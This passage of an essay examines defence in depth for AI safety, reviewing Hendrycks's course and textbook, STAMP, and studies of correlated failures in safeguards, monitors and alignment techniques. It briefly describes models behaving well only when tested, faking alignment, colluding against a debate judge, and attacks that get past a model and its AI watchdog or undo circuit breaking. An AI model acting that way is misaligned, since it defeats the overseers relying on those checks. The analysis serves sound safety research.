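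Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants have low accident rates. They attributed this to habits such as studying near misses and letting any employee raise an alarm. Hendrycks reports doubts about how far these habits will transfer. These organisations know their technology almost completely and have used much the same processes for decades, which isn't true of AI developers. Some of the organisations have also had several near misses, and it is unclear whether good management or luck kept these from becoming disasters.

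Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. It divides a system into levels, such as government, company management, and the people and machines doing the work. Each level imposes constraints on the one below to keep it out of unsafe states. Accidents happen when these constraints are missing or inadequately enforced.

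An analyst who uses STAMP describes four aspects of a system:

- the unsafe conditions to avoid, and who or what prevents each of them
- the ways in which enforcement could weaken over time, for instance because employees skip checks under competitive pressure
- the knowledge that operators, human or automated, need about how the system works and its current state
- the political and cultural pressures on those who make the decisions.

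For the lander, the constraint would be that the thrusters must stay on until the craft has landed. The software controlling the thrusters had the wrong information about the craft's position. An analyst could find this problem by asking what information the software would receive at each stage of the descent, without assuming that any part was broken.

STAMP also differs from the Swiss cheese model in how it explains major accidents. The textbook contrasts the view that systems tend to drift towards higher risk with the old assumption that major accidents occur when random events coincide. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" model describes this drift as a series of small decisions that each seem harmless. If no accident follows soon, people start to think the precautions were unnecessary. This can weaken several layers together, making their holes more likely to line up than if they had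 opened at random.

### Are the lessons consistent?

Hendrycks recommends layers of defence and then calls the Swiss cheese model, the best-known picture of them, outdated. These positions are mostly compatible because defence in depth is advice about design, while the Swiss cheese model is a theory of how accidents happen. Several safeguards can be better than one even if many accidents don't consist of a hazard passing through a row of holes. Hendrycks also says that component failure models are good at finding direct causes but overlook others. It is common to teach a simple model first and then show where it fails.

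The estimate of one nine per layer is harder to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. It treats the layers' effects as independent, but Hendrycks later emphasises interactions and gradual drift. He mentions early on that layers may interact in complex ways, yet he doesn't say when the estimate would still hold.

The course and textbook also apply the systemic models less. The reviewer complained in 2022 that the course introduced STAMP and never applied it, and the textbook's pages on STAMP still have no worked example involving AI. Hendrycks does apply the idea of drift, using an example in which competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks a powerful model, and a malicious person uses it to release a deadly pathogen. He concludes that broad measures are needed as well as narrow technical ones.

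### The course in 2025 and 2026

The diagram is less prominent in the textbook than it was in the 2022 course. Each of the four areas had its own part of the course, but in the textbook they share one of eight chapters. Safety engineering has its own chapter, followed by one on complex systems.

Teachers were still using this version in 2025 and 2026. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson invited political scientists to take the course online between November 2025 and February 2026, at about five hours a week. A seminar at the University of Freiburg went through Hendrycks's textbook chapter by chapter, including the one on safety engineering.

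*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, October 2026) announced a free introduction to AI safety on Coursera, an online teaching platform. On his course website, Hendrycks calls it an abridged and updated version of the textbook. The Coursera course has three modules, which cover AI's current abilities and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. Safety engineering no longer has its own module, although the website still lists it among the main topics of the full course. That list emphasises the safety of the social and technical systems around AI and does not mention layers of defence. On the website, Hendrycks doesn't present this change of emphasis as a change of mind about layered safety.

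## When do extra layers fail to add safety?

Suppose a developer has four layers of protection against the same hazards, and each layer misses 20% of them. If the layers are independent, a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others more likely. The share of hazards that gets past all four is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Now suppose there is also a shared failure, a single condition that disables all four layers in 5% of cases. For example, they might all run on one server that sometimes crashes. In the other 95% of cases they work as before, so the share that gets through is

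0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.0515

This is about 5.15%, or 32 times as much as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failure, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps.

| Layers | Hazards missed if all layers are independent | Hazards missed with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers that each miss 20% | 0.16% | 5.15% |
| Five such layers | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| Four such layers, plus one that misses 50% but runs on a different server | 0.08% | 2.58% |

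A fifth layer on the same server lowers the total only to about 5.03%, and adding more layers there could never bring it below 5%. A much worse layer on a different server cuts the total in half.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would miss 24% of hazards overall, which does not look much worse than 20%. A developer who multiplied the four miss rates would expect about 0.33% of hazards to get through, but the real figure is more than 15 times higher.

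Hendrycks estimates in his textbook that a new layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk. The fifth layer in this example catches 80% of hazards whenever the server is running, but removes only about 2% of the remaining risk.

### Do the four areas fail together?

In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call their four research areas "interconnected and interdependent". They mean that progress in one area helps with the others, not that the layers lack independence. Their example is anomaly detection, which can reveal proxy gaming, spot suspicious activity on a network and trigger fail-safes.

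Several safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same tool. If one detector catches proxy gaming, notices intruders and triggers the fail-safes, an attacker who blinds it weakens all three safeguards. Areas that help one another do not necessarily fail together. A better anomaly detector may help a company notice intruders, but if the detector breaks, the company's passwords and encryption still work.

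The AI itself can also cause several layers to fail together. Models sometimes show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only during tests could cause every layer that relies on tests to fail, from safety training to screening before release.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Hendrycks is not alone in recommending layers. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, also uses the Swiss cheese model, and OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how much protection such layers would give if they had the same weaknesses. They judged seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes.

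Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three "share almost all failure modes". All of them can fail if a model pretends to be aligned during training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. One failure mode they don't all share is collusion between AIs, which threatens the other two but not reinforcement learning from human feedback.

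Techniques with fewer of these weaknesses tend to have bigger drawbacks for developers. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would avoid most of the seven failure modes, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it. Developers may therefore be least willing to adopt the layers that would add the most independence.

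Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining two techniques of moderate cost. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. Each technique can work in several cases where the other fails. Debaters might collude against the judge, but this wouldn't affect representation engineering. Representation engineering might miss deception that a model learned early in training, but debate could expose it.

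They write that the two techniques together prevent almost all of the failure modes, but that both can fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way, for example by being honest only in familiar situations. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine it with current training methods.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned from the literature about which failures could occur, and did not measure how often failures coincide. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their study mainly covers redundancy within alignment, which is only one of Hendrycks's layers. If anything, the study supports his advice to work in several areas. Dung and Mai consider the omitted approaches promising additions because these differ so much from the ones in the analysis.

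### Measuring shared mistakes

Layers can fail together even when nothing connects them, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a mathematical model of this, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985, to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. For a given task, b is the probability that the writer introduces a flaw, and t is the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that a flaw gets through is

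P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if tasks that are hard for the writer also tend to be hard for the checker.

Suppose that 10% of tasks are hard. The writer introduces a flaw in 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, and the checker misses flaws at the same rates. Each fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, 1% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw, but the actual figure is 3.25%. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio between the two figures on tasks with known flaws, instead of assuming that products from different companies are independent.

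In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests, and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Every program had the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its hard or ambiguous parts.

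Redundancy still helped a great deal. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about 68% of the groups had no failures. Layers that sometimes fail together can therefore be worth having, although multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit.

Language models make similar mistakes on exam questions too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that Hendrycks created. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate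 models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Ghanem cites another study that found the same trend, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the study corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

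The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than this, and a higher κ means their mistakes are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

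The researchers also asked nine models to judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. If models that monitor other AIs have the same bias, they will be worst at catching errors in the models most like themselves.

Both studies used models that are now old, and exam questions are very different from safety failures. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation but did not establish its cause. They also mention an example from safety research. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests. Later work found that the two safeguards work in much the same way, so a developer who uses both may have less protection than it seems.

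### Combining two safeguards

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well two safeguards work together to keep language models from knowing things that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this with questions on related but harmless facts. The first safeguard filters texts about the subject out of the training data, so that the models never learn it. The second, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of the subject.

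Each safeguard covered a hole in the other. Filtered models stayed largely ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, but they could answer questions if the attacker put the relevant text in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with that text in the prompt, but further training soon undid the circuit breaking, even on material unrelated to biology. Models with both safeguards also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one.

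No model withstood an attack that combined further training with a helpful prompt. The training presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied what the filter had removed. The two safeguards had different holes, as they should under the Swiss cheese model, but the attacker could use a different method to get through each one.

O'Brien and colleagues studied models that anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let outsiders retrain it, which blocks half of the combined attack. That protection lasts only until someone steals the model, so it depends on cybersecurity, which Hendrycks classes as part of systemic safety.

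### Added complexity

An extra safeguard can also interfere with existing ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false information about the subject to the training data. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

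Hendrycks warns on page 193 of his textbook that more layers make a system more complex and may interact in ways that nobody intended. In his example of avoiding a virus, a person's immune system and reduced contact with others are both layers of defence. Someone who meets very few people is exposed to few germs, which could weaken their immune system.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson describes NASA's flight tests of an experimental aircraft with a redundant computer control system. All the software problems found in the tests came from the part that managed the redundancy, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. The much simpler control software worked perfectly.

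The aircraft was probably the AFTI F-16, a modified fighter described in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988). Earlier digital control systems needed at least four parallel channels to continue a mission after any two failures. Its designers hoped to save money by using three, with an analogue system as a further backup. After one channel had failed, the system therefore had to work out which of the other two to trust if a second went wrong. Such decisions need their own software, which can also have errors.

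Leveson adds that overconfidence in redundancy contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight. The rocket's backup navigation unit ran the same software as the main one, and both shut down because of the same error. Duplicate parts are useful when a part may wear out or break, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

These cases are a good reason to keep layers simple and separate, but a weaker reason to have fewer of them. The F-16's extra channels also protected it against broken hardware, which perfect control software could not have done. Many layers for AI also need no system to coordinate them. For example, a company can filter its training data and secure its servers without connecting the two measures.

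### Attackers who look for holes

The calculation at the start assumes that hazards arrive by chance. In Reason's model, too, an accident occurs when the holes line up by chance. But an attacker can search for a way through, and Ghanem adds that an attacker who finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly.

A persistent attacker can get past several independent layers. If a single attack has a 0.16% chance of getting past four of them, someone who tries 1,000 different attacks has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Ghanem points out that attacks on one model often work on others with a similar structure, so an attacker who defeats a model may defeat its AI watchdog with the same attack. A very capable attacker may also get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, ten consumer antivirus programs may be no better than one at stopping a government's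 hackers.

Layers can still help against attackers, because failed attempts give defenders a chance to respond. If each failed attack carries a 1% risk that the company notices and permanently bans the attacker, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 14%, even with unlimited patience. This defence requires someone to watch for failed attempts, and it doesn't work if the attacker can open a new account or has their own copy of the model.

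Ghanem's remedy is to use layers of different kinds. Conventional tools that analyse code, and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, do not share a language model's blind spots. But each covers only certain kinds of flaw, and none can establish whether the specification itself is right. People can check that, although Ghanem warns that a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. He suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict.

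### The cost of spreading effort

Every layer takes money and people that could have gone into another one. Suppose a developer could spend the same budget either on the four layers from the first example or on a single layer that misses 1% of hazards. The four layers are the better choice if they are independent, since together they miss 0.16% of hazards, but the worse choice if they have the shared failure, since they then miss 5.15%.

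Whether extra layers help also depends on the size of the budget. The first few researchers on a problem usually find the easiest improvements, so a large organisation gains by moving some people to a neglected area. But a single researcher who divides the week among four safeguards may finish none. Some measures are also worth far more than others. In the COVID-19 pandemic, faster vaccine trials might have saved more lives than another precaution of the kind in Hendrycks's virus example.

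Easy layers may also draw people away from working on a difficult but essential one. If safety depends on giving very capable AI systems the right goals, simpler safeguards may not make up for failing to do so.

These drawbacks are smaller for a whole field than for one team. The four areas need different skills, so an expert in network security who moved to alignment research might contribute little there for years. The field can also follow Hendrycks's advice to pursue several areas at once while each team concentrates on a single layer.
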